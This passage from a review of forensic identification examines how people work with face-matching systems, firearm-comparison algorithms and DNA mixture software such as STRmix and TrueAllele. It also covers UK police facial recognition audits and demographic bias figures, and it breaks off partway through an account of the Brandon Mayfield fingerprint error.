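| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor; people knew how accurate | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor; people knew only that it was right on "most" pairs | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

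Every accurate system improved people's scores by 7 to 10 percentage points, but people using the system always did worse than the system alone. In the first row, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong with help, while the system got two wrong. At least 12 of the participant's errors must therefore have been on pairs where the system had shown the correct answer.

People also failed to correct many of the system's errors. In the fifth row, the system was wrong on only eight pairs, each of which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Someone who corrected those eight errors and otherwise agreed with the system would have scored 100%. Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would be more accurate than the system in this condition, but they averaged 82.9%, and seeing the system's wrong answer lowered accuracy even on these easy pairs.

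Seeing the similarity value or knowing the system's accuracy made no clear difference to how well people did. The poor system neither helped nor harmed their performance, even when they had not been told how poor it was, so they were not simply obeying it.

People also tended to have more trouble with the pairs on which the system was most likely to need their help. Mated pairs that received lower similarity scores from the real network tended to be harder for people (a correlation of 0.56). Among nonmated pairs, higher scores went with more human errors, but the link was weaker (a correlation of −0.27 between score and human accuracy). This overlap makes people less useful as partners than the examiner in the invented example, who was right about the one pair that the program got wrong.

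Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared these results with statistical models of how well two decision-makers could do together. They found the teamwork "highly inefficient" and closest to the worst of the models they tried. Mueller and colleagues likewise report that none of their participants matched the 100% accuracy of the real program that helped them.

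These participants were members of the public earning a small fee. Professionals might take more care, but job experience does not guarantee better results. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier study in which White, Dunn and colleagues gave students and passport officers lists of eight faces that a commercial program had picked from millions of photographs. Both groups made errors on more than half the lists, although the officers used such software every day. In a similar study by Heyer and colleagues, professional facial reviewers and novices both made more errors as the lists got longer.

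Carragher and Hancock suggest fusion as a possible remedy, because the person would judge the faces without knowing the system's answer and a formula could weight each judgement by past accuracy. They add that the person would still need a way to flag blatant mistakes, since programs sometimes make errors that any human would notice. Their experiments did not test this arrangement. Fusion would suit a laboratory that wants the examiner to form an opinion before the program's check, but the examiner would no longer make the final decision.

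### What trust in the system changed

Some people may be better than others at working with a program. In the first of the five experiments, skill at matching faces did not predict who gained most from the system. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, therefore looked at trust. They recruited 160 members of the American public online, who judged 40 face pairs alone and another 40 with a simulated system that was correct on 38 of them (95%). Their accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, which was still below the system's own accuracy.

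The published averages imply that, with the system's help, the average participant correctly answered about 1.1 of the two pairs the system got wrong, but wrongly answered about 2.6 of the 38 it got right. Participants therefore averaged about 1.5 fewer correct answers than the system alone.

Before the assisted half, participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability, each from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted confidence from trust to get relative trust, then calculated how much of the possible improvement each person achieved. For example, someone who went from 26 correct answers to 33 gained seven of a possible 14, or half. People with higher relative trust tended to achieve more of the possible improvement (a correlation of 0.32).

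Participants were also asked directly whether they trusted the system to help them. The 130 who said yes improved by a median of 10 percentage points, and the 30 who said no improved by a median of 6.25. Neither group reached the accuracy of the system alone.

Trust also made people worse at catching errors. The system made two errors in each set, and the table shows how many of these participants judched correctly without help and with the wrong answer on the screen. The last difference is barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

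| | Without help | With the wrong answer on screen |
|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the system | 1.55 of 2 | 1.06 of 2 |
| People who did not | 1.57 of 2 | 1.33 of 2 |

Trusting the system helped overall in this test because agreeing with it was right on 38 pairs and wrong on two. After a database search, the top candidate is often the wrong person, so the same habit of agreeing would lead to false identifications.

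The researchers measured trust rather than assigning it at random, so people who trusted the system may have differed in other ways. But self-confidence was nearly unrelated to accuracy, so many people who overruled the system because they felt sure of themselves had little reason to. Trust also did not depend on seeing proof. Participants learned whether the system was right on only three example pairs, yet 14 of the 30 who had distrusted it said after the assisted half they trusted that it had helped them.

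Thirty-seven participants beat the system, and 15 of those scored 100%. They were slightly better than average at matching faces alone, and Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers might look for people who combine skill with trust in automation. But one set of 40 pairs isn't enough to distinguish lasting ability from luck. The three people who scored 100% without help all made errors in the assisted half.

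Carragher and colleagues call for tests of professionals who have experience with these systems. Forensic facial examiners are more accurate than the public, so they might correct more errors, but they might also be more confident in overruling correct answers.

### Lay listeners and an automatic voice system

*Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu et al., 2022) compared lay listeners with an automatic system on recordings that reflected the conditions of a real case. The system was more accurate, which is evidence against a judge or juror relying on their own ears instead of a validated system. The listeners were not experts, so the study does not show whether a trained phonetician could improve on the system.

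### Cartridge cases: the public against an algorithm

Cuellar, Gonzalez and Dror (2022), in *Human and machine similarity judgments in forensic firearm comparisons*, concluded that untrained people beat an algorithm. They recruited two groups of 120 people, none of them trained firearms examiners, through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of images of fired cartridge cases from 0 to 100.

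The algorithm compared only the marks from the breech face, the part of the gun that the base of the cartridge case presses against when the gun fires. It rotated one image to find the highest correlation with the other and used that correlation as the match score. The researchers then selected mated and nonmated pairs from the top and bottom quarters of each type's scores. The first group of participants saw only low-scoring mated pairs and high-scoring nonmated pairs, whose scores overlapped. The second group saw high- and low-scoring pairs of both types.

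| Pairs | Average human rating, first group | Average human rating, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Mated, high algorithm score | Not shown | 65.5 |
| Mated, low algorithm score | 49.0 | 50.3 |
| Nonmated, high algorithm score | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| Nonmated, low algorithm score | Not shown | 28.7 |

Both groups gave the difficult mated pairs clearly higher ratings than the difficult nonmated ones. But the researchers had chosen those pairs because the algorithm did badly on them. A test of pairs that people confuse would have favoured the algorithm in the same way. People also saw more of the evidence, because their images included the dent left by the firing pin, which the algorithm did not use. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest giving the algorithm the whole image.

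The ratings also varied widely around these averages. In the first group, the ratings for each kind of pair had a standard deviation of about 27. If they followed bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a difficult mated pair would exceed one of a difficult nonmated pair only about 71% of the time, which is better than guessing but far too unreliable for an opinion in court.

Cuellar and colleagues also report that people were worse than the algorithm at judging similarity within the nonmated pairs, since they rated high-scoring and low-scoring pairs about the same. But the algorithm's own scores defined those two groups, so the result shows that people disagreed with the algorithm about which nonmated pairs looked more alike, not that they were wrong. There is little support, then, for the proposal that people should first separate matches from non-matches and the algorithm should then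 grade the similarity. The more modest conclusion that people picked up information this algorithm missed is sound.

### Cartridge cases: examiners against a computer method

Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2021), in *Firearm examination*, tested practising examiners. They received 73 completed answer forms from 32 forensic institutes in the Americas, Europe, Asia and Oceania. Individual examiners, 65 qualified and four in training, completed 69 of the forms. The other four forms came from institutes whose examiners could share the work.

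Everyone examined resin copies of the same cartridge cases. The analysis covered 48 comparisons, 36 mated and 12 nonmated. In each nonmated comparison, the two guns were of the same make and calibre and had fired the same brand of ammunition. Examiners judged the breech-face marks and the firing-pin marks separately. For each set of marks, they had to choose whether the evidence favoured the same gun or different guns, then indicate whether they would report that decision in a real case or call it inconclusive. The computer method measured the marks in three dimensions and found the position in which the two surfaces correlated best.

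| Marks | Judged by | Mated comparisons correct | Nonmated comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breech face | Computer | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| Breech face | Examiners | 95.4% | 86.2% |
| Firing pin | Computer | 94.4% | 100% |
| Firing pin | Examiners | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Both together | Computer | 97.1% | 100% |
| Both together | Examiners | 97.2% | 88.2% |

Examiners and the computer did about equally well on mated comparisons, and the computer did better on nonmated ones. But the test had only 12 nonmated comparisons. Even with no errors in 12 comparisons, the true error rate could be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also set the computer's thresholds using scores from the test itself, which may have made it look more accurate than it is. On the other hand, the computer had to give an answer for every comparison, while examiners could decline to judge marks they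 considered unsuitable.

The examiners' error rates of 12% to 14% on nonmated comparisons are not casework rates, because examiners had to decide whether the marks matched even when they would have reported "inconclusive". Counting only the errors they would have reported, examiners made false identifications in about 7% of all nonmated comparisons, including the inconclusive ones, for each kind of mark. They also had less information than in casework, because the researchers had scratched out another kind of mark that often helps examiners.

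When examiners would have reported "inconclusive", the side they had chosen was right about 80% of the time. A laboratory that records only "inconclusive" loses this information, which a fusion formula could use.

The case for combining examiners with the computer also depends on whether they make the same errors. Examiners' ratings of evidence strength correlated only weakly with the computer's scores on mated comparisons (0.38 for breech faces and 0.32 for firing pins), and hardly at all on nonmated ones (0.11 and −0.07). Mattijssen and colleagues suggest that combining the two could therefore make firearms examination more accurate, but they did not test this. The low correlation could mean that examiners and the computer each detect things the other misses. It could also mean that examiners' ratings vary a lot at random, in which case averaging several examiners might help more than adding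 the computer. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from 12 nonmated comparisons.

A formula would also need to correct the examiners' overconfidence. On 21 of the forms, examiners used numerical ranges to express the strength of the evidence. "Strong support" for a common source, for example, meant an LR between 1,000 and 10,000. There were three mated comparisons for every nonmated one, so if the ratings were correct, no more than about one in 3,000 such decisions should have been wrong. Most actual error rates were much higher than the ratings implied. A laboratory that multiplied those LRs by the computer's would give the examiners far too much weight. Mattijssen and colleagues recommend studying whether feedback on past performance would help examiners set their numbers correctly.

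Firearms examiners may also find a program's output hard to judge. Krishnan and Hofmann (2021), in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, argue that giving examiners a final score with an explanation is not enough, because most have little statistical training. They propose matching the program's steps to the ones examiners already follow. To compare two bullets, an examiner lines up the scratched areas around one with those around the other and checks whether they agree all the way round. If the program shows its result for each area, the examiner can see where it differs from their own. This could give examiners a better reason to trust or overrule the program than their general confidence in it or in themselves. But they would still see the program's results before deciding, so a laboratory would need to test whether examiners using it do better than the program alone.

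## DNA software: studies of what analysts put in and what they accept

Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio (LR) for a complex DNA mixture by hand, so analysts use their skill to choose the program's inputs and judge whether its output is plausible.

### How the program reaches an LR

A modern DNA profile covers about 20 places in the genome, called loci. At each locus a short stretch of DNA repeats, and the number of repeats varies between people. The variants are called alleles and are named by their number of repeats, so allele 12 has 12 repeats. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and an instrument plots each allele as a peak whose height roughly reflects how much of it was in the sample. A person inherits one allele from each parent and so normally shows at most two peaks at a locus. Three or more peaks suggest a mixture of DNA from more than one person.

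Copying is erratic when the sample holds only a few cells. A real allele may not appear (drop-out), a stray one may appear (drop-in), and copying errors leave small false peaks, called stutter, beside the real ones. A short peak next to a tall one could be stutter or the allele of someone who left very little DNA. Older methods classed each possible genotype (a person's pair of alleles at a locus) as present or absent. Probabilistic genotyping instead gives each combination of genotypes a weight. The most widely discussed programs, including STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix, use peak heights as well as positions.

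Some of these programs find the weights by a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program guesses each contributor's genotypes and share of the DNA, predicts the peaks and compares them with the real ones. It then changes the guess slightly, usually keeps changes that improve the fit, and repeats this many thousands of times. In STRmix, a combination's weight depends on how much of the search the program spends on it. In outline, the calculation at one locus is:

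LR = sum of (weight × probability of the genotypes if the suspect contributed) ÷ sum of (weight × probability of the genotypes if the suspect did not)

Each sum covers all the genotype combinations, and the program multiplies the results across loci. Because the search is random, two runs on the same data give slightly different LRs.

### The analyst's choices

Most programs need a signal threshold, a peak height in relative fluorescence units (rfu) below which the laboratory ignores peaks as possible noise. Raising the threshold removes more noise but also discards more real alleles. TrueAllele has no threshold and models the small peaks too.

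Most programs also need the number of contributors. Four alleles at a locus require at least two people, but three people who share alleles can produce the same four peaks. Relatives share more alleles than strangers do, so analysts are more likely to undercount contributors who are related.

The analyst then chooses the two hypotheses, which DNA specialists call propositions. Usually the first is that the suspect and some unknown people contributed DNA, and the second is that only unknown people did. If the swab came from a victim's body, the analyst can assume under both propositions that the victim contributed. The laboratory also chooses a reference population to supply the allele frequencies, and often a correction for shared ancestry within that population.

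*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for NIST, reproduces a textbook example by Bright and Coble that shows the effect of these last choices. The example has two loci, two contributors and one fixed set of peaks.

| Assumption | LR |
|---|---|
| The victim contributed | 4,143 |
| All contributors are unrelated, with no correction for shared ancestry | 2,895 |
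| All contributors are unrelated, with a 1% correction | 1,144 |
| The alternative source is the suspect's untested brother | 8 |

None of these figures is a mistake, but the last one applies to a different question and matters only if the brother could have left the DNA.

### Two contributors or three

Suppose a locus shows four peaks, at alleles 12, 14, 16 and 18, and each allele has a frequency of 10% in the population. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore peak heights and assume that no allele is missing and no peak is false.

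If a suspect with alleles 12 and 14 is one of two contributors, the other must have the remaining alleles, 16 and 18, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. If he is not a contributor, two unknown people must carry all four alleles between them. There are 24 ways to arrange the alleles, each with a probability of 0.1⁴, so the total probability is 0.0024. The LR is 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or 8.3. With three contributors, if he is one of them, 110 arrangements of the two unknown people's alleles fit, with a total probability of 0.011. If he is not, 1,560 arrangements of three unknown people's alleles fit, with a total probability of 0.00156. The LR falls to 7.1.

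If a suspect has two copies of allele 12 and there are only two contributors, the other contributor would have to supply 14, 16 and 18. That is impossible for one person, so the LR is 0. With three contributors, 60 arrangements fit (0.006), and the LR is 3.8.

| Suspect's alleles | LR, two contributors | LR, three contributors | LR if both numbers were equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
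| 12 and 14 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 12 and 12 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The second suspect goes from excluded to weakly implicated because the analyst counted one more person. A real program allows for missing and false peaks, so it would report a very small likelihood ratio instead of 0. The change for the first suspect is small at this locus, but over 20 loci like it, it would multiply to a factor of about 28.

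The last column does not assume a single number of contributors. *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles* (Weir, Buckleton and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Slooten and Caliebe that the overall likelihood ratio (LR) is a weighted average of the LRs for each number of contributors. Each weight depends on how well that number explains the peaks and how plausible it was beforehand.

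### Checks before accepting a run

The analyst first checks that the random search has settled. Programs usually run several searches from different starting points, and the Gelman-Rubin statistic compares the variation between them with the variation within each. A value near 1 means that the searches have ended up in the same region, but that region may be wrong, because searches run with the wrong number of contributors can also agree.

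The analyst next checks whether the result fits the visible profile. If a locus has two tall peaks and two short ones, the program should normally give most weight to the combination in which one person has the tall pair. Each contributor's estimated share of the DNA should also fit the peak heights across the profile. The analyst can also look at the LR for each locus. If 19 loci support the suspect being a contributor and one counts heavily against it, one of his alleles may have dropped out, the analyst may have mislabelled a peak, or the real contributor may be his relative.

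Repeat runs show how much a likelihood ratio (LR) varies because of chance in the software's search. Butler and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which three laboratories, including the FBI's, ran STRmix on identical input from 265 profiles. More than 92% of the LRs agreed to within a factor of ten. One laboratory ran the profiles with larger differences ten more times, and the diagnostics pointed to five causes of the poor precision, which suggests that they can identify unstable results.

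Analysts can also check a result by running a second program. Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, recommend this especially for mixtures with little DNA, after comparing STRmix and EuroForMix on 428 mixtures. According to a critique reported by Weir and colleagues, some of the comparison's technical faults were serious enough to make data worthless. But a separate comparison of the two programs in 2021 uncovered a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter. Two programs may still agree on a wrong answer if the analyst enters the same wrong number of contributors in both.

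### What the guidelines require

The FBI's Quality Assurance Standards apply to laboratories that contribute to the US national DNA database. A laboratory must validate its mixture methods on samples with the range of contributors, DNA amounts and mixing ratios that it expects in casework, and base its written procedures on the results. An outside auditor has to approve each validation study once. Analysts take proficiency tests twice a year.

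The Justice Department has adopted a verbal scale from SWGDAM, the American working group on DNA methods. A likelihood ratio (LR) from 2 to just under 100 is called "limited support", one up to 10,000 is "moderate", one up to a million is "strong" and anything higher is "very strong". The DNA commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics asks experts to state the propositions, information, assumptions, data and model behind an LR. Under British guidance, analysts should record why they chose their propositions.

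These rules leave laboratories free to choose different methods. British laboratories use different chemistry and statistics for mixtures, according to the government's *Proficiency testing guidance*. Butler and colleagues also quote a 2024 article, co-written by the STRmix developer John Buckleton, which points out that no guidance for this software requires a test of calibration.

### Laboratories given the same mixtures

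*DNAmix 2021* explains that most studies of this kind predate the software, a gap that the project of the same name set out to fill. In an early phase, 134 participants from 67 laboratories assessed 29 mixtures. Pairs of laboratories following their own procedures agreed on whether a mixture was suitable for comparison only 66% of the time. Whether a suspect gets an LR at all therefore depends partly on which laboratory the police use.

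*Inter-laboratory Variation in Interpretations, Comparisons, and Statistical Analyses of DNA Mixtures* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the main phase. The researchers sent plots of the peaks in eight mixtures to 106 participants from 52 laboratories and received 765 responses. Each mixture came with the profile of a "person of interest", who had contributed to the mixture in some packets but not in others.

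Participants wrongly excluded true contributors much more often when those people had supplied less than 8% of the DNA, which here meant 25 trillionths of a gram or less, about four cells' worth. Most false inclusions came from one mixture, where the person of interest was a contributor's sibling. Most errors of both kinds occurred alongside a wrong estimate of the number of contributors. In the worked example, changing this number moved the result for the second suspect from exclusion to support. Miscounting may not have caused the participants' errors, though, because a faint contributor is hard both to count and to recognise.

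Hicklin and colleagues suggest that missing someone who contributed very little DNA perhaps should not count as an error, because a laboratory's procedures largely determine how little DNA it can interpret. That is reasonable if the laboratory's report says the test could not detect such a small amount, but harder to accept if it says the evidence excludes the person.

Laboratories that share a program can agree closely when there is plenty of DNA. In the *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, the LRs for one strong sample ranged from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹, a tenfold gap that would make no practical difference. For another sample, some participants excluded the person of interest or called the result inconclusive, while others gave LRs from 20,000 to 8 million. At prior odds of 1 to a million, the lowest of those LRs gives a probability of about 2% that the person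 contributed, and the highest gives 89%. The number of contributors had the largest effect on the LRs, followed by decisions to leave out loci, differences in reading the peaks and, last, chance variation between runs.

Results can vary much more when laboratories also choose their own programs and propositions. In a commercial proficiency test that Butler and colleagues describe, participants' estimates of the number of contributors to a four-person mixture ranged from three to five. Seven LRs fell below 1, supporting the wrong proposition, and the rest ranged from 10² to 10²⁸.

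Boodoosingh, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *An Inter-laboratory Comparison of Probabilistic Genotyping Parameters and Evaluation of Performance*, isolated the effect of laboratory settings by combining 155 mixtures with STRmix settings from eight laboratories. They found that, for LRs above 50, different settings would lead to a different or misleading conclusion less than 0.05% of the time. However, they generously counted LRs as similar if the true contributor still scored higher than 99.9% of the general population, even if the LR dropped from 10 million to 10,000. The result is therefore much less reassuring about the size of the LR a jury hears than about whether the program links the right person to the mixture.

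### STRmix and TrueAllele in a drug case

The best-known disagreement between programs arose in a federal drug case in California. The defence had two drug packages tested for DNA. For one, TrueAllele gave an LR of 1 over 1.2 million and STRmix gave 1 over 24. Both figures favoured the defendant. With even prior odds, the STRmix result gives a 4% probability that he contributed DNA, while the TrueAllele result gives a probability of less than one in a million.

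The prosecution retained William Thompson as an expert and, unusually, tried to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge never ruled on whether to exclude it. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement. In a 2023 case study, *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, Thompson compared the programs locus by locus. He argued that courts need to know the limits within which such software is valid, and that laboratories in cases like this may be working at or beyond those limits.

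Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) replied first, in *Commentary on*, a letter to the journal that had published the case study. Mark Perlin's company, Cybergenetics, makes TrueAllele. They attributed the gap to how much data each program received. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks at 21 loci, while STRmix, with a threshold of 40 rfu, had used 24 peaks at 14 loci. They ran STRmix again at other thresholds.

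| Program and threshold | Peaks used | LR |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 1 over 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu | 24 | 1 over 24 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 1 over 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 1 over 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, no threshold | 210 | 1 over 1.2 million |

The table partly supports their explanation. Lowering the threshold moved the STRmix result close to TrueAllele's. But STRmix gave a stronger result with 38 peaks than with 54, and both were stronger than TrueAllele's with 210, so more data did not always produce a more extreme LR. The agreement at 10 rfu also does not show that either program was right, because nobody knows whose DNA was on the package.

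They also pointed out that TrueAllele had given two pairs of alleles a probability of about 0.0002 each, whereas Thompson had discussed why it gave them zero. Thompson had called the floor that TrueAllele places on its likelihood ratios ad hoc, and they replied that it came from a validation study.

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, including Buckleton, replied from the STRmix side in *Commentary On* (2024), another letter about the case study. They objected to Thompson's proposal to test the effect of varying the threshold in casework, because an analyst would then have several LRs and no sound way to choose among them. In their view, a laboratory should set its threshold according to whether the extra peaks are reliable, not according to the LRs they produce. They also thought that an analyst unsure whether there were two or three contributors should combine the possibilities, as in the last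 column of the worked example, instead of reporting separate LRs. Weir and colleagues, who summarise the reply, add that the small peaks below the threshold do seem to support excluding the defendant. They also mention doubts about how the bag had been stored and handled. An LR concerns whose DNA is present, not how it got there, so even a perfect calculation might have revealed little about who possessed the drugs.

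Cybergenetics takes the opposite view on thresholds and wants their effect studied whenever a laboratory uses STRmix on a mixture with little DNA. A laboratory can meet both demands by fixing its threshold in advance, reporting the result it gives and disclosing how much the LR changes at other settings. This prevents the analyst from choosing a preferred result and shows the court that the LR of 24 could have been 3 or 30 million.

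Mixtures of known origin are a better test of the programs than one disputed package. Butler and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Greenspoon and colleagues, who made 152 comparisons between STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 prepared mixtures. The LRs were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 26%. The researchers thought the difference was likely to affect the conclusion in only 9% of comparisons, partly because they treated LRs between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as uninformative. That range would include STRmix's LR of 1/24. In the worst case, a four-person mixture, STRmix gave an LR of more than a million and TrueAllele gave less than one in a million for the same person. The programs differed most in how they handled missing alleles and stutter.

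The DNAmix results are also relevant to the California case. The only LRs that gave very strong support to the wrong side favoured excluding people who had contributed a small share of the DNA. This does not show that TrueAllele was wrong about the defendant, but a very small LR from a faint sample deserves the same scrutiny as a very large one.

### What remains untested

Butler and colleagues tried to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is and concluded that they could not give a general answer. One reason is that an LR depends on assumptions, so a mixture has no single true LR to check a result against. Laboratories can still test whether a large set of LRs is calibrated, but this is difficult for very large values. Checking an LR of a billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons with people who did not contribute to the mixture, although statistical shortcuts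 can reduce the number.

The other reason is that the public data are too limited. Butler and colleagues found 20 validation summaries from forensic laboratories, many of which had graphs but no individual LRs. Several laboratories offered to show their full studies privately. The reviewers declined, because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. They recommend that laboratories publish each test mixture's composition, settings and LR, so that an expert can find the results for samples like the one in a case. They also criticise proficiency tests for relying mostly on single-source samples and simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA.

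Newer work fills some of these gaps. DNAmix tested analysts on faint contributors and relatives, but it supplied finished plots, so it could not measure differences in how laboratories extract and copy DNA. Such differences can have a large effect on the LR. In a 2022 comparison that Butler and colleagues cite, the same laboratory processed 30 samples both on a rapid DNA instrument and by its standard method. For about 9 of them, the two LRs were at least ten orders of magnitude apart. *Stutter Modeling in Probabilistic Genotyping for Forensic DNA Analysis*, a 2025 study, used 156 mixtures from real Portuguese cases. As with fingerprints from casework, nobody knows the true sources for certain, so the study can show how much a modelling choice changes an LR but not which version is correct.

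It is also unclear which input matters most in general. The STRmix exercise ranked the causes for its own samples, but *Exploring sources of variation in analyzing complex forensic DNA samples* (2025), a conference paper, notes that earlier research had varied one input at a time without comparing the effects of different inputs. Analysts also have to decide whether to accept a run, but none of these studies hid a faulty run among good ones to see whether analysts would reject it.

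## Inspections and known errors in police use

Most of the studies so far end once someone has compared the items. Inspections and court cases also cover how detectives use the result to decide whether to arrest somebody.

### The police inspectorate on face searches

HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on retrospective facial recognition on 11 November 2026. In a retrospective search, police take a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell and compare it with stored photographs, mostly of people held at police stations. The inspection covered police forces and the National Crime Agency, but did not examine live cameras. The Home Office requested the inspection after tests found bias in the program that searches the national database.

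UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Operators therefore had results from about 216,000 searches to check. A search counts towards the 74% even if everyone it returned is innocent, so the figure is not a success rate.

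Once an operator has confirmed a match, the investigating officer is supposed to review it and look for other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence", meaning that they were leads. The inspectors also found that some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

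A printed warning on each result, like the one OSAC wants on unreviewed fingerprint results, would help investigators who do not know the rule more than those who know it but are short of time.

Some users also uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made the results less reliable. In the experiment by Barragan and colleagues, an algorithm's decision influenced people more when masks hid part of the face. A poor image may therefore weaken the search and make the reviewer rely more on its results.

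CaraComp reports that police do not always log their searches. Without a log, a defence lawyer may never learn that the case began with a face search, and an inspector cannot include that search in a sample. The inspectors' phrases "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are not error rates, and missing records would make a rate hard to calculate.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

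The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has also audited police use of retrospective searches in Leicestershire and live facial recognition in Essex, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Essex Police had already paused its live deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

In August 2026 the ICO published a wider report, *Facial recognition in law enforcement*. The ICO had audited a sample of forces in England and Wales and found that their compliance with data protection law was mixed, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live systems than for retrospective searches.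 The ICO wanted senior officers to take responsibility for the technology and staff to have proper training. It also wanted clear records of where images came from and who received them, and checks on accuracy and bias.

Visibility may explain the difference between live and retrospective use. A live deployment is a planned operation in a public street, while an officer can request a retrospective search from a desk without anyone outside the force noticing. The audits tested whether forces could account for their use of the technology, so a force could pass even if its operators often chose the wrong face.

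### Thresholds and ethnic bias in the national database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) reports that the database holds about 19 million custody images and gets around 25,000 face searches a month. At the setting police used, the program returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But "in a limited set of circumstances", it was more likely to return innocent people from some groups.

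The NPL's full report, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, gives the size of the difference. It measured how often the program returned someone when the person in the image was not in the database, so any result was wrong.

| Person in the image | Searches that returned a wrong person | Number per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
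| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. A larger database contains more look-alikes, so the rates in daily use may differ from those in the test.

The government and the police replied that trained people check every result. These checks reduce errors, but they do not remove the disparity unless operators are stricter with the groups that the program handles worst. Suppose operators wrongly accept a fifth of the innocent people they see, which is about how often untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study accepted the highest-scoring nonmated pairs. Of every 10,000 searches, about 110 would then lead to a wrong Black suspect and about one to a wrong white suspect. The ratio between the groups would be the same as before the check.

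Police can also raise the score threshold. According to documents seen by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered this in 2024 after learning of the NPL's results, and it greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

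So of every 100 searches, 42 that used to return somebody no longer did. Some of those 42 would have produced the offender and others only innocent look-alikes, but the two percentages don't separate them. To find out how often the higher threshold misses offenders, the police could take searches where other evidence led to a conviction and count how many of the offenders had scored below it. Without that count, nobody can properly judge either the complaint about lost leads or the case for the higher threshold.

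The regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after the police did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office has bought another program, which the *Summary* says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. The inspectors still reported bias in November 2026. A top rank in accuracy tests does not guarantee equal treatment either. CaraComp cites a finding, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, that the top-performing system of March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio that large can come from two very small rates, so a police force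 would need to know the rates themselves.

### Brandon Mayfield

Expert checks do not always prevent mistaken identifications. Fingerprint examiners have more training than operators of face searches, yet four experts agreed on the wrong man in the best-known fingerprint error.

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag containing detonators in a van near one of the stations. They developed latent prints on the bag and sent digital images to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven minutiae in one of the prints and searched it against a database of about 47 million people. The system returned 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

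The examiner identified Mayfield as the source. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of the unit agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory stood by its conclusion and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it.

FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony the authorities want to secure. The court appointed an independent expert, Kenneth Moses, lead author of the AFIS chapter cited earlier. On 19 May Moses agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that they had identified the source as Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left jail on 20 May after two weeks, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. In 2006 the US government apologised and paid him $2 million.

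The Justice Department's Inspector General investigated and published the findings in 2006. The inquiry traced the error to several causes that reinforced one another:

- **A close non-match:** Mayfield's print really did resemble the latent print, with as many as ten points in similar positions, the kind of resemblance that a search of a very large database tends to find.
- **Circular reasoning:** Once the examiners had seen that resemblance, they began to find further features in the blurred latent print because Mayfield's print had them.
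- **Unreliable fine detail:** They took tiny marks, such as the apparent shapes of ridge edges and pores, as further agreement, although these vary between impressions of the same finger.
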